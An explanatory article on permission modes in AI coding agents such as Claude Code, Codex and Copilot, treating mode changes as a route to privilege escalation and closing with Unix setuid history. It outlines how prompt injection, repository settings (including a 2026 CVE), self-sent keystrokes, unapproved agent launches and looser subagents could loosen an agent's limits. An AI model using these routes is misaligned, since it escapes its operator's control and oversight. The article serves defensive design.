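# Mode switching in AI agents as a route to privilege escalation

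## What a permission mode is and what it controls

A permission mode is a named setting in an AI agent that determines which actions the agent can take freely, which need someone's approval, and which the surrounding software blocks. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex offer several. Some modes require approval for every edit, and most products have one that requires almost none. A mode change is any event that moves an agent from one mode to another. It can take a single keystroke or one line in a settings file, and it can allow the agent to do things it could not do before, even within the same task. The setting therefore needs its own protection, much as an administrator's password does.

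A chatbot only produces text, so if it recommends deleting a file, a person has to delete it. An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a file editor, a browser or a shell (the program that runs typed commands). The model in an agent still only produces text, but some of that text is a tool call, a structured request to change certain lines in a file or run a command. A separate program, the scaffold (sometimes called a harness or a runtime), carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. Since every edit and command passes through the scaffold, it is the natural place to enforce limits.

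A gate is the check the scaffold makes before it runs a tool call. The scaffold then allows the call, asks someone about it, or refuses it. In a typical example from Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the agent tries to run a JavaScript project's tests, and the screen offers four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. The second and third answers affect more than the command on the screen, since the second saves a new rule and the third changes the mode. The operator, who runs the agent and sets its rules, normally chooses the answer.

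Gates exist partly because models make mistakes and partly because agents read material that strangers wrote. Prompt injection happens when an agent follows text from an outside source as an instruction instead of treating it as data. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) lists web pages, tool results and comments on proposed code changes among the places where such text can appear. The mode determines how much an injected instruction can achieve. According to Snowflake's *Permission modes*, a guide to the data company's coding agent CoCo, the operator would see the injected command under default approvals and could reject it, but with approvals bypassed "it just runs".

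Privilege escalation means gaining the power to do something that the rules in force did not permit. An operator can legitimately move an agent to a looser mode. If the agent enters that mode without the operator's consent, whether because of an injected instruction or while finishing a job, it has escalated its privileges, even if the new mode permits everything it does next.

### The six modes of Claude Code

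Claude Code had six permission modes in late November 2026. The table follows Anthropic's documentation from that month and leaves out any rules the operator has added.

| Mode | Runs without asking | Asks about | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | File reads in the working directory; a fixed set of read-only commands | Most edits, other shell commands and network access | Very little |
| acceptEdits | The same, plus edits and common file commands (create, move, copy, delete) in the working directory | Other shell commands; changes outside the working directory | Very little |
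| plan | Reads; exploratory commands that a second model approves | Other commands, if that second model is not available | Edits, until the operator approves a plan; commands that the second model rejects |
| auto | Reads and edits in the working directory; whatever else the second model approves | The first file read outside the working directory | Whatever the second model blocks |
| dontAsk | What Manual runs without asking | Nothing | Everything that Manual would ask about |
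| bypassPermissions | Nearly everything | A few cases, such as deleting the home directory | Very little |

The second model in the table is an action classifier, which allows or blocks the agent's actions before they run. By default it blocks running code straight from the internet, deploying to production and sending sensitive data to outside addresses, among other things. Manual used to be the built-in starting mode, but since version 2.1.283 interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor start in auto. If new users change no settings, a model rather than the user reviews most of the agent's riskier actions.

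Anthropic intends dontAsk for automated build jobs, where nobody is present to answer prompts and the operator has listed the permitted actions in advance. It recommends bypassPermissions only inside an isolated container or virtual machine, and warns that the mode "offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions". On Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start in bypassPermissions as root unless it detects that it is in a sandbox.

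A protected path is a file or directory, often holding the agent's own configuration, to which writes get extra checks. Claude Code's protected paths include its settings directory, Git's internal records and the scripts that run whenever a shell starts. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the September edition of the same documentation, Manual and acceptEdits prompt the user before such a write, auto sends it to the classifier, dontAsk refuses it and bypassPermissions lets it through. An allow rule in a settings file does not change this. Anthropic says the checks are meant to prevent accidental corruption, but they can also stop an agent from changing the file that sets its limits.

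### Rules on top of the mode

The mode sets a baseline, and the operator can add rules for particular tools or commands. An allow rule lets matching calls run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the call. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if another rule is more specific. If one rule denies every command of Amazon's cloud tool and another allows the command that lists stored files, the listing command stays blocked. Docker's *Permissions* gives a different order, with deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules, so an allow rule there can prevent the prompt that an ask rule would require.

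Deny rules apply in every Claude Code mode, including bypassPermissions, where allow rules have no effect because the mode already allows nearly everything. But a deny rule for a shell command matches the command's text, so it can miss the same operation written another way, and Anthropic cautions that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". An installed mod, an add-on that runs code inside Claude Code, can also approve a call that a deny rule refuses. By default, it can't do so if the session uses a company login or the machine has managed settings, which an organisation's administrator controls and which users, projects and agents cannot override.

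The mode and the rules together form the policy. A gate is then a function that takes an action and a policy and returns one of three results:

*f*(*a*, *P*) ∈ {allow, prompt, deny}, where *P* = (*m*, *D*, *Q*, *A*)

Here *a* is the tool call with its arguments, *m* is the mode, and *D*, *Q* and *A* are the deny, ask and allow rules. Leaving aside exceptions such as protected paths, Claude Code works out the result as follows:

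1. If *a* matches a rule in *D*, the result is deny.
2. If not, and *a* matches a rule in *Q*, the result is prompt, or deny in dontAsk mode.
3. If not, and *a* matches a rule in *A*, the result is allow.
4. If no rule matches, the baseline of mode *m* decides.

When the result is "prompt", what happens next depends on who is there to answer. According to Qoder's *Permissions*, which documents a coding agent with very similar modes, a prompt becomes a question to the person at the terminal, a denial in an unattended run, and a request to the host program when the agent runs inside other software. Claude Code behaves much the same way. A scripted run that sets no mode starts in Manual and denies any call that would need approval, unless a rule or a connected program approves it. In Auto mode, the function needs the conversation as a third input, because the classifier reads that too. If an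 operator has written "don't push", for example, the classifier blocks pushes that the default rules allow.

A mode change replaces *m* but leaves *a* as it was, so the gate gives a different result for an identical tool call. Some tool calls can also alter *P*, for instance by writing to a settings file. A policy that handles every ordinary action correctly but allows those writes offers little protection, since the agent can replace it.

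### One task in four modes

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug in an open-source project. It edits a source file in the working directory, runs the project's tests, and pushes the result to the public repository it has been working in. The operator has configured no rules or sandbox, and has started an ordinary terminal session in which bypassPermissions is not available.

In Manual mode, Claude Code shows a prompt before making the edit. Plan mode blocks the edit until the operator approves a plan. Auto mode applies it immediately without running the classifier, which skips edits inside the working directory unless they touch a protected path. In dontAsk mode, Claude Code refuses the edit.

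In manual mode, the operator must also approve the test run. In plan mode, the classifier decides whether to allow it, or the operator does if the classifier is unavailable. The classifier also decides in auto mode, where an ordinary test run should normally go ahead because it is not on the default list of blocked actions. In dontAsk mode, the tests run only if the operator has written an allow rule for them, as an operator usually would for a build job.

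The push matters most, because other people may copy published code before anyone can withdraw it. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before pushing. In plan mode, a push counts as a shell command, not an edit, so it is handled like the test run. The default rules of auto mode allow a push to any branch of the repository in use, even if the repository is public, except branches whose names mark them as release targets. The classifier is supposed to block the push if it contains secrets or personal data, overwrites history by force, or goes to someone else's repository that the operator has not named. In dontAsk mode, Claude Code refuses the push.

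Of the two remaining modes, acceptEdits runs the edit and prompts for the other two actions, while bypassPermissions runs all three. A deny rule that matches the push command would block the push in all six modes. An ask rule instead would prompt the operator even in auto and bypassPermissions, but in dontAsk the push would still be refused.

### Why the modes do not form a ladder

Ranking the modes from strict to loose, and treating any step toward a looser mode as an escalation, would work if each step loosened the treatment of some actions and tightened none. Deny is stricter than prompt, and prompt is stricter than allow. By that measure dontAsk is stricter than Manual, despite its name, because it denies actions that Manual would prompt for. Moving an agent from dontAsk to Manual gives it a chance to obtain approvals it could not obtain before.

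Plan and Manual modes cannot be ranked by strictness. Plan blocks the source edit that Manual would ask about, but it may run the tests without asking, which Manual would not do. Auto and acceptEdits cannot be ranked either. Auto runs the tests without asking, unlike acceptEdits, but it blocks a forced push that an operator in acceptEdits could approve. A safeguard that detects looser modes by their position on a list will therefore misjudge some mode changes, so it has to compare how the two modes handle particular actions.

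The same permission mode can enforce different restrictions in different sessions. An operator can start a terminal session with bypassPermissions available but not active, intending to switch to it later. Anthropic explains that Claude Code does not enforce plan mode's restrictions in such a session. The model is still instructed to plan without editing, but if it attempts an edit anyway, the edit runs without a prompt. The September documentation applied this exception to any session with bypassPermissions available. By late November, the exception covered only interactive terminal sessions, and plan mode kept its restrictions in scripted runs and in the VS Code chat panel.

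The exception turns an enforced limit into an instruction the model can ignore. Soldani distinguishes four layers of control: instruction, permission enforcement, sandboxing and operating-system isolation. Only instruction is advisory, and Soldani considers confusion among the layers the most common cause of loss of control. For example, a line in a project file telling the agent never to push is only an instruction, whereas the scaffold enforces a deny rule whatever the model tries.

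### Modes and sandboxes

The mode determines whether the agent has to ask before running a command, while a sandbox is a set of operating-system limits on what the command can reach once it runs. An operator who approves the test run is approving a program that, without a sandbox, can open any file the operator's account can open. A deny rule on a file of passwords blocks Claude Code's own reading tools and the common shell commands that it recognises, but not a test script that opens the file itself. A sandbox can block the script because the operating system applies the limits to the command and every process it starts.

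Sandboxes also have gaps. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, while the permission system controls its other tools. The sandbox also cannot distinguish useful actions from harmful ones inside the permitted area, so a sandboxed command can still delete the whole working directory.

The permission mode and the sandbox affect each other. With the sandbox on and its default settings, Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without a prompt, because the sandbox is meant to replace the need for approval. By default, Claude can also retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and in bypassPermissions mode that retry needs no approval. Changing the mode can therefore weaken the sandbox even when the sandbox settings stay the same. A stricter sandbox setting turns the retry off.

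### How other products divide the same ground

Codex has separate settings for the two controls. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists three sandbox modes (read-only, workspace-write and danger-full-access) and three common approval policies (untrusted, on-request and never). Lecture slides from UT Austin call them "two orthogonal knobs", one for what the agent can access and one for when it must ask. The effect of an approval policy depends on the sandbox mode. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, an agent with the policy "never" can only read files in the read-only sandbox, but has no restrictions and no prompts with full access.

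Codex's default combination of workspace-write and on-request would treat the bug fix differently from Claude Code's Manual mode. The edit and the tests would run without a prompt because both stay inside the workspace, but the push would need approval because it uses the network. OpenAI's newer page *权限* (the Chinese edition of its permissions guide) describes an option that sends such requests to an automatic reviewer instead of the operator, and notes that changing the reviewer does not widen the sandbox.

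In VS Code, GitHub Copilot has three permission levels, which Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls Manual, Assisted and Allow all. Assisted uses a second model to review calls, as Claude Code's auto mode does, but sends calls the model does not approve to the operator, whereas Claude Code would normally block them. The sandbox is a separate setting that stays in force at every level. Setting a terminal command to "false" makes Copilot ask for approval instead of blocking the command, and Copilot may approve read-only or sandboxed commands before checking the rule. An operator who expected this setting to work like Claude Code's deny rules would therefore have less protection than expected. Copilot also has an Autopilot setting, which approves every tool call and answers the agent's questions automatically. Microsoft classes Autopilot as an agent mode, not a permission level,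 so checking only the permission level would miss it.

Snowflake's CoCo offers Default Approvals, Auto (in preview) and Bypass Approvals, with an optional sandbox for terminal commands. A few tools, including the one that runs code in a live web page, require approval in every mode. CoCo's approval mode applies to the whole machine, unlike Copilot's levels, which apply to one chat session. A CoCo operator who turns on Bypass Approvals for a harmless task in one chat also turns it on for every other chat in every project on that computer.

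## Who may change the mode

Authority over a permission mode is the power to cause a mode change that the scaffold will carry out. It is separate from the rights that any mode grants, just as an employee may be authorized to sign payments up to a limit without having any say over that limit.

The gate described earlier takes an action and a policy. A second function can describe who may change the mode:

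*g*(*x*, *m* → *m′*) ∈ {allow, prompt, deny}

Here *x* is the party behind the change (the operator, the author of a settings file or the agent, for example), *m* is the current mode and *m′* is the new one. Let *R*(*x*, *m*) be the set of modes that *x* can reach from *m* without anyone else's consent, including *m* itself. The actions open to *x* then go beyond those that *m* allows:

Power(*x*, *m*) = { *a* : *f*(*a*, (*m′*, *D*, *Q*, *A*)) = allow for some *m′* in *R*(*x*, *m*) }

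A strict mode limits an agent only if the agent cannot switch itself to a looser one. If an agent in Manual mode could switch itself to bypassPermissions, it could do everything bypassPermissions allows, and Manual's prompts would only add one step. Soldani lists six questions for an organisation considering Claude Code. The first is which mode each group of staff should start in and who may change it.

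Claude Code cannot directly identify who is changing the mode. It receives a keystroke, a launch flag or a line in a file. Its rules are therefore based on which of these routes the change came through, and each rule depends on an assumption about who controls that route.

### The mode a session starts in

A new terminal session takes its mode from the launch flag. Without a flag, it uses the defaultMode setting, or the built-in default if defaultMode isn't set. Several files can contain defaultMode. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks managed settings first, followed by command-line settings, the project's local file, the project's shared file and the operator's user file. Everyone who clones the repository gets the shared file, while the local file holds one person's overrides for that project. For most settings, a value in either project file therefore overrides the one in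 the operator's user file.

Claude Code makes exceptions to that order for the two modes that remove most prompts. Otherwise, the author of a repository could turn off prompts on a stranger's computer. The table applies to interactive terminal sessions where no administrator has disabled either mode.

| Route | Who controls it | auto | bypassPermissions | Other modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch flag | Whoever starts the program | Takes effect | Takes effect, after a first-time warning | Take effect |
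| Managed settings | The administrator | Takes effect | Takes effect, after a first-time warning | Take effect |
| User file | The operator | Takes effect | Takes effect, after a first-time warning | Take effect |
| Project's local file | Normally the operator | No effect; built-in default applies | No effect; session starts in Manual | Take effect |
| Project's shared file | Anyone who can commit to the repository | No effect; built-in default applies | No effect; session starts in Manual | Take effect |

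The exceptions prevent the repository's author from changing the mode. A developer who clones a project to read it has not agreed to let that author decide what runs without a prompt. The local file is normally the operator's own, but it usually sits inside the project folder, and a repository can contain a file of the same name. That is probably why Claude Code treats the two files alike here.

The order of the checks matters too, as a flaw made public in March 2026 shows. Claude Code displays a trust dialog when someone first opens an unfamiliar folder. According to *CVE-2026-33068 Detail* (2026) in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, versions before 2.1.53 read the mode from the repository's settings before deciding whether to display that dialog. A repository whose settings specified bypassPermissions could therefore make the program skip the dialog and put the user in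 the permissive mode without their agreement. GitHub scored the flaw 7.7 out of 10 and classed it as reliance on untrusted input in a security decision.

Version 2.1.53 fixed the flaw, but a project file could still set the mode to bypassPermissions until Anthropic removed that ability in version 2.1.257. Between those releases, a user who trusted a folder could also be accepting the mode its author had chosen.

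The current rules let a repository loosen permissions to some extent. If an operator's user file sets the mode to Manual and they open a project whose shared file sets it to acceptEdits, the project's value applies. The agent can then edit and delete files in the working directory without asking.

If a project file sets the mode to auto, Claude Code ignores the value, but Anthropic explains that it then uses the built-in default instead of the operator's user file. That default is now auto for these sessions, so an operator who had chosen Manual could still end up in auto. The documentation does not discuss this combination, and a troubleshooting note on the same page describes a session with the misplaced setting as starting in Manual, so the result may depend on the version and the account. The launch flag avoids the problem because it has the highest precedence.

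Other ways of running Claude Code further limit a repository's control over the starting mode. Conversations in the VS Code extension ignore project settings when choosing their starting mode and use the editor's own user settings. A cloud session runs on a fresh clone of the repository, which includes the shared project settings file but not the operator's user settings file. If the repository requests bypassPermissions, Claude Code silently ignores the request and starts in the mode that the operator sees in the menu. Anthropic's stated reason is that a repository's checked-in settings should not be able to start a cloud session in that mode. Cloud sessions also ignore a request for dontAsk, a strict mode, so the rule cannot be only about keeping permissive modes out.

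Whoever starts the program controls the launch flag, and an agent with a shell can start programs. It could try to launch a second agent that runs without approvals and delegate the work to it. In Manual mode, the operator would see the launch command in a prompt. In auto mode, the classifier's default rules block the launch of an agent loop that has neither human approval nor a sandbox.

### Why bypassPermissions has to be available from the start

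An operator can enter bypassPermissions only if someone enabled it at launch, through a flag or a setting that the table lists as accepted. Anthropic does not explain the restriction, but it means that the mode's availability is decided before the agent has read anything. Text on a web page that the agent opens later therefore cannot lead a tired operator to switch the running session into that mode. The rule also makes it harder for operators to enter the mode out of impatience, because they would have to restart the session.

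The first interactive session with bypassPermissions enabled opens with a warning that the operator must accept, taking responsibility for whatever the agent does without permission checks. If the operator declines, the program closes. Accepting adds a line to the operator's user settings file, and later sessions skip the warning. A background session cannot show the warning, so it looks for that line only in user or managed settings. If the line is only in the project's local settings file, the session ignores the request for bypassPermissions. This means that, at least in background sessions, a file in a project folder cannot accept the warning for an operator who never saw it.

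Claude Code's refusal to run in this mode as root, mentioned earlier, protects the system from the agent itself. An ordinary account cannot overwrite the operating system or read other users' private files, so its limits still apply without permission prompts. Root has no such limits. Sandboxes are presumably exempt because they set their own limits. Claude Code also refuses bypassPermissions in any session the operator starts in restricted mode.

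Since version 2.1.311, an operator can also turn off the prompt that bypassPermissions still shows before deleting the home directory and similar places. Claude Code reads this option only from the environment that launches it, not from settings files, so a repository can't set it. Claude Code also ignores the option when one session starts another, which would stop an agent from setting it for a copy of itself. Anthropic warns against treating this second limit as a security boundary.

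### Loosening takes more authority than tightening

Claude Code accepts many restrictions from any source but is more selective about grants. A project's deny and ask rules apply at once, but its allow rules take effect only after the operator accepts the trust dialog, which lists them. For a few settings, a stricter value from a lower-priority source even overrides an administrator's looser one. For example, a project file can block the file tools from reading outside the working directories even if managed settings permit it. This makes sense because an unwanted restriction mostly interrupts work, while an unwanted grant can expose or destroy data.

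Allow rules in the project's local file normally need no trust step, since the operator wrote them. If Git tracks the file, however, it could have come with the repository, so Anthropic treats it as part of the repository despite its name and applies its rules only after the trust step.

Administrators can disable auto and bypassPermissions with one setting for each, which stops developers who want fewer prompts from using those modes. Setting Manual as the managed default does not enforce it, because the launch flag takes precedence at start-up and the operator can change mode afterwards. Likewise, sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, start in Manual unless someone has chosen otherwise, but auto and bypassPermissions remain available.

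Since version 2.1.251, a session in auto mode leaves it when an administrator's ban on the mode reaches the session. Previously, the session stayed in auto mode until it ended, so a developer could keep using the mode after the ban by keeping a session open. Both settings also work from an ordinary user file, where operators can use them to lock themselves out.

A program that embeds Claude Code can also supply managed settings. By default, Claude Code ignores these if administrators have deployed their own. If Anthropic's option to merge the two sets is turned on, the program's settings can tighten the administrator's policy but not loosen it.

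Anthropic also has authority over the mode. It can turn auto off from its own servers, and sessions that would have used auto then start in Manual. When it made auto the built-in default, it changed the starting mode of people who had never chosen one and showed them a notice in the first affected session. People who had saved a different mode in their user file kept it. On most plans, Claude Code asks them once whether they want to switch to auto and keeps their setting if they decline.

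### Changing the mode during a session

In the terminal, the operator changes mode by pressing Shift+Tab, which cycles through Manual, acceptEdits and plan. The cycle also includes auto when the session can use it, and switching to auto doesn't trigger a confirmation prompt. The dontAsk mode is never in the cycle. If both auto and bypassPermissions are available, bypassPermissions comes first, so an operator going from plan to auto passes through it.

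This route assumes that a person presses the keys. An agent with a shell may be able to send keystrokes to its own terminal window, and the scaffold could not easily distinguish them from the operator's. Auto mode's default rules block this, and Anthropic says the classifier treats it as the agent changing its own permissions or oversight.

Answering a permission prompt with "switch to auto mode" also changes the mode. The option appears on prompts for Bash shell commands in Manual and acceptEdits modes when auto is available. Claude Code omits it when an ask rule or a hook (a script the operator has attached to tool calls) forced the prompt. Auto mode would still show such prompts.

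Software that embeds Claude Code can change the mode with a function call. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the new mode applies immediately to all later tool requests. The developer of the host program then controls the mode, and users have as much control as its interface gives them.

A chat message such as "you may do anything now" does not change the mode, because it is only an instruction to the model. If chat could change the mode, any text that the model mistook for the operator's could change it too. Typing a slash command in the chat box does start plan mode, because the scaffold interprets the command directly. The agent also has tools for entering and leaving plan mode, so a request to "make a plan first" may lead it to change the mode through a tool call. In auto, the operator's messages affect the classifier's verdicts, as in the earlier "don't push" example,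 but the session remains in auto.

An operator may change mode while the classifier is still examining an action. Suppose the agent is in auto mode and wants to run a database script, and the operator switches to Manual just before the classifier approves it. In Manual, the script would never have gone to the classifier, so Claude Code discards the approval and prompts the operator. If the operator had switched to dontAsk, Claude Code would deny the action.

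In the notation above, the classifier computed *f*(*a*, *P*) for a policy that no longer applies. Acting on the result would let the classifier rule on an action after the operator had removed its authority to do so. The rule discards a verdict only if the new mode would not have sent the action to the classifier. A verdict on a shell command can remain valid after a switch from auto to plan, because plan mode normally sends such commands to the same classifier.

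### Approving a plan

When an agent in plan mode finishes its plan, the operator can approve it and let the agent work in auto mode, approve it and review each edit by hand, or send the agent back to keep planning. Approval also ends plan mode. Approving the plan and changing the mode could look like a single decision, since an agent that may not edit anything can do little with an approved plan.

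The two parts of the answer differ in scope, though. Approving the plan endorses the steps written in it, while choosing the mode determines how the gate treats every later action, including actions outside the plan, until someone changes the mode again. An operator can reasonably approve a plan and still want to see each edit. These are two decisions by the definition above, and Claude Code distinguishes them to the extent that it offers manual review as a separate option.

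The permissive option depends on how the session started. If auto is not available, the option is to accept edits automatically. If the operator enabled bypassPermissions at launch, the option is to switch to that mode for the rest of the session. The same menu position can therefore grant three very different levels of permission. Someone who has approved a dozen plans by habit could grant the highest level for a plan that changes one line, although the consequence is written on the label in capital letters.

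Shift+Tab adds to the risk of confusion. During planning it leaves plan mode without approving anything, but at the approval prompt it approves the plan. To leave without approving, the operator has to press Escape first. Ordinary file-change prompts had a similar problem before version 2.1.235. An operator who pressed Shift+Tab to close the comment field while typing a comment approved the action for the rest of the session and lost the comment.

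A program that answers for the operator can also approve a plan. Whether a third party's answer may change the mode is a separate question.

### What subagents inherit

A subagent is a second agent that the main one starts for part of a job. It has its own instructions and may have its own permission mode, written in the file that defines it. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* makes the effect of that mode depend on the main session:

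- In acceptEdits, auto or bypassPermissions, the subagent runs in the same mode as the main session, whatever its own file says.
- In plan, the subagent stays in plan. If its file says dontAsk, Claude Code also denies actions that would otherwise have led to a prompt.
- In Manual or dontAsk, the subagent runs in the mode its file names, with exceptions for bypassPermissions and for auto where auto is not available. A file that names no mode leaves it in the main session's mode.

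The exception for bypassPermissions dates from version 2.1.267. Before that, whoever wrote a subagent's file could give the subagent a mode that the operator had not given the main session. For plugins, which are add-on packages that often come from third parties, Claude Code goes further and ignores the subagent's mode altogether. The stated reason is security.

When a subagent inherits bypassPermissions, it can't run any command that the main agent couldn't already run, so inheritance doesn't expand what the two can do together. It may still make damage more likely. Anthropic warns that subagents can have different instructions and behave in a less constrained way than the main agent, and that in this mode they get full access to the system without permission prompts.

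A code reviewer defined with its mode set to plan can still change files if it is called from a session in bypassPermissions, which operators may not expect. Withholding tools works better than setting the mode, because Claude Code applies a subagent's tool list in every mode. The list has to leave out the shell as well as the editing tools, since shell commands can write files.

The more serious case is a strict main session. For example, a build job in dontAsk may be allowed to run tests but not to edit files. If a subagent's file sets its mode to acceptEdits, the main agent can give the subagent an edit that the scaffold would have refused the main agent. The main agent decides when to delegate, so it can use the looser mode through the subagent.

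Whether this counts as privilege escalation depends on who wrote the file. If the operator wrote it for this purpose, the operator has consented in advance. But subagent files can also come with a repository. Under the documented rules, a repository's subagent can run in auto while the session that started it is in Manual, even though the same repository's settings file cannot put the session into auto. An operator who wants to prevent this can write a deny rule against particular subagents or against starting any subagent.

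### When a new rule has the effect of a mode change

Adding an allow rule is not a mode change under a strict definition, but it may have much the same effect. An operator in Manual who allows every shell command has given up most of what Manual provides, though the screen still shows Manual.

When a Claude Code session enters auto mode, the scaffold suspends allow rules broad enough to let the agent run code of its choice. These include rules that allow all shell commands, script interpreters, package managers' run commands or starting subagents. Otherwise, these actions would match a rule and never reach the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one for a project's test command, stay in force, and the suspended rules return when the session leaves auto mode. Entering auto mode therefore replaces *m* and temporarily shrinks *A*.

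A rule can also last longer than a change of mode. If an operator answers a prompt by switching to auto, the switch applies to the current session. If the operator chooses "yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that normally applies to every later session in that repository. Approvals for file edits end with the session.

The test that covers both cases is whether a change from policy *P* to *P′* makes the gate looser for any action:

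*f*(*a*, *P′*) is looser than *f*(*a*, *P*) for at least one *a*

Anyone who can change the mode or the rules without consent controls the policy. Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most permission edits to the running session. Its main defence against edits by the agent is to treat these files as protected paths.

Moving a session to another folder can change the policy too, because the new folder's project rules apply immediately. Claude Code first asks the operator to trust an unfamiliar folder and lists the allow rules that would take effect. The agent cannot call the command that moves the session, so it cannot switch to a folder with looser rules.

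### Fixed and changeable modes

Bernstein, a program that starts and coordinates several coding agents, does not let the mode change during a run. The operator picks one of four modes at startup. Each rule has a severity, and the mode determines which severities are enforced. Bypass enforces only critical rules, plan adds high ones, auto adds medium ones, and default enforces everything. When a mode does not enforce a rule, the rule's result becomes "allow".

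Unlike Claude Code's modes, these can be ranked from strictest to loosest, because each step toward bypass relaxes some rules and tightens none. The names can mislead anyone who uses both products. Bernstein's plan mode is looser than its auto mode and allows a tool call that matches no rule, whereas Claude Code's plan mode would block an edit. If an operator supplies a mode that Bernstein does not recognise, it falls back to default, the strictest of the four.

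The only reason Bernstein's *Permission modes* gives for fixing the mode is that every rule and approval gate then applies it consistently. Security is a stronger reason. With a fixed mode, *R*(*x*, *m*) contains only *m* for every party, including the agent, so an injected instruction, a misdirected keystroke or a hasty approval cannot loosen the mode during a run. Some operating systems fix the security label on a process in a similar way. Anyone investigating an incident also needs to know only one mode to interpret every decision in the run.

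The drawback of a fixed mode is that it has to suit the whole job. Bernstein's guide recommends the strictest mode that lets the agent finish without constant intervention, and suggests switching from default to the looser auto mode when the prompts become a nuisance. If the mode is fixed, the operator has to start another run to make that switch. An operator who expects too many prompts near the end may well choose auto from the beginning, and the agent then holds the extra power for hours before it needs it.

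Anthropic, by contrast, defends its changeable modes because an operator can start with a restrictive mode and loosen it as trust builds, for example by switching to acceptEdits after reviewing the agent's first approach. The agent then has less power when the operator knows least about how it will handle the task. But this trust has limits, because editing ten files sensibly shows little about how the agent will respond to a hostile web page.

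Being able to change an agent's mode is at least as useful for tightening its permissions as for loosening them. An operator who becomes suspicious of an agent in auto mode can switch it to plan mode and keep the conversation. If the mode were fixed, the operator could only let the run continue or stop it. Mode changes do make the record of a run harder to follow. Soldani notes that Claude Code can export mode changes to an organisation's monitoring system, and that each event raised while it processes a prompt includes that prompt's identifier. An investigator can use these records to work out which request an agent was handling when its mode changed.

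Claude Code's treatment of bypassPermissions combines the two designs. Claude Code fixes at launch whether that mode is available, and the operator can then switch freely between the other modes. This works best when operators leave bypassPermissions disabled. Someone who enables it just in case loses the enforced restrictions of plan mode in an interactive terminal, even if they never switch to bypassPermissions.

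## How operating systems handle a change of privilege

Operating system designers had to choose between fixed and changeable privileges decades before AI agents existed. An operating system's core, the kernel, controls access to files, memory and devices, and gives each process (a running program) limited rights. Some processes need extra rights for part of their work, so the kernel needs rules for gaining privilege and giving it up. Several of these rules have failed in ways that a scaffold could repeat when it lets an agent change mode.

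### Controlled entry

A processor executes every instruction in kernel mode, but in user mode it blocks those that could, for example, take over a device or another program's memory. When a program needs something done in kernel mode, it makes a system call. The call switches the mode and, in the same step, jumps to an address that the kernel fixed in advance, so the program cannot carry on with its own code in kernel mode. The kernel's code checks the request, does the work and returns the processor to user mode before the program resumes.

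An ordinary tool call resembles a system call because the agent submits a request and the scaffold's fixed code decides whether to carry it out. A mode change is unlike a system call because the same model keeps choosing the actions afterward. When an agent switches from Manual to bypassPermissions, the model does so with almost no checks.

Unix extended the idea of controlled entry to ordinary programs. Dennis Ritchie of Bell Laboratories invented the set-user-ID bit, which marks a program file so that the program runs with the rights of the file's owner instead of those of the person who starts it. The command for changing a password is a typical "setuid" program. Its file belongs to root, the account with access to everything, so the program can edit a password file that the user cannot. The user can exercise root's rights only through what that program does.

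The sudo command, which runs another command as a different user, relies on the same bit. It starts as root, checks a rules file to see whether this person may run that command, usually asks for their password, and then runs the command or refuses. Windows uses elevation prompts for a similar purpose. A narrow sudo rule still ties the extra power to fixed behaviour. But many administrators have a rule that allows any command, including a root shell, where they can run further commands without another check. Switching an agent to bypassPermissions is a similarly open-ended grant.

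Whoever starts a privileged program also controls the conditions it starts in. *No New Privileges Flag*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, lists some of the defences this made necessary. The loader, which prepares a program to run, treats certain environment variables differently when the program is setuid. An unprivileged process cannot change which directory counts as the top of the file system, because it could then put a false password file where a setuid program expects the real one. Claude Code takes a similar precaution when one session starts another, by ignoring the environment option that turns off the last deletion prompts.

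### Unclear rules for changing identity

A setuid program should give up its extra rights as soon as it no longer needs them. *Setuid Demystified* (Chen, Wagner and Dean, 2002) showed how difficult this was on Unix. Each process has three user IDs. The real ID identifies the person who started it, the effective ID determines most access decisions, and the saved ID stores an identity the process can switch back to. A process drops root temporarily by removing it from the effective ID while keeping it in the saved ID. To drop root permanently, it has to remove root from all three.

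A Claude Code session with bypassPermissions available but not active is much like a process with root in its saved ID. Both run under tighter rules for now but can return to looser ones.

The best-known call for changing identity, also named setuid, sometimes drops privilege temporarily and sometimes permanently. Chen and colleagues compared three systems of the time:

| Effective ID of the caller | Linux 2.4.18 and Solaris 8 | FreeBSD 4.4 |
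|---|---|---|
| root | Changes all three IDs | Changes all three IDs |
| Any other user | Changes only the effective ID | Changes all three IDs |

Early Unix had no saved ID, so a process that gave up root could not get it back. The two main branches of Unix solved this separately, one by adding the saved ID and the other by letting a process swap its real and effective IDs. The POSIX standard, which was supposed to reconcile them, made the result of changing IDs depend on whether the process had "appropriate privileges" and left each system's developers to define that term.

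Sendmail, a widely used mail program, ran into the ambiguity twice. Version 8.10.1 started as root to write to the mail queue, then called setuid to return permanently to the ordinary user's identity before doing anything risky. On Linux, the number of IDs that setuid changes depends on a separate flag that root processes normally have. In kernels before 2.2.16, a bug let a process clear that flag while still running as root. A local user could therefore start Sendmail with the flag cleared, so that setuid changed only the effective ID but still reported success. The saved ID was still root, so an attacker who later took over Sendmail through another bug could regain root privileges.

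Sendmail's developers then made the program safer by running it with the rights of a special group instead of root, starting in version 8.12.0. The program used the equivalent call for groups to drop those rights. But that call clears the saved group ID only for a process running as root. Because Sendmail no longer ran as root, the call left the saved group ID in place, and the program could regain the group's rights.

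Chen and colleagues found reading the kernel source slow and error-prone, so they wrote a program that put a process into each possible combination of IDs, made each call and recorded the combination that followed. The results exposed mistakes in the manual pages of both Red Hat Linux and FreeBSD. They also revealed a Linux bug in which a process could remove root from all three IDs and still have root's access to files, because Linux keeps a fourth ID for the file system and one call failed to update it.

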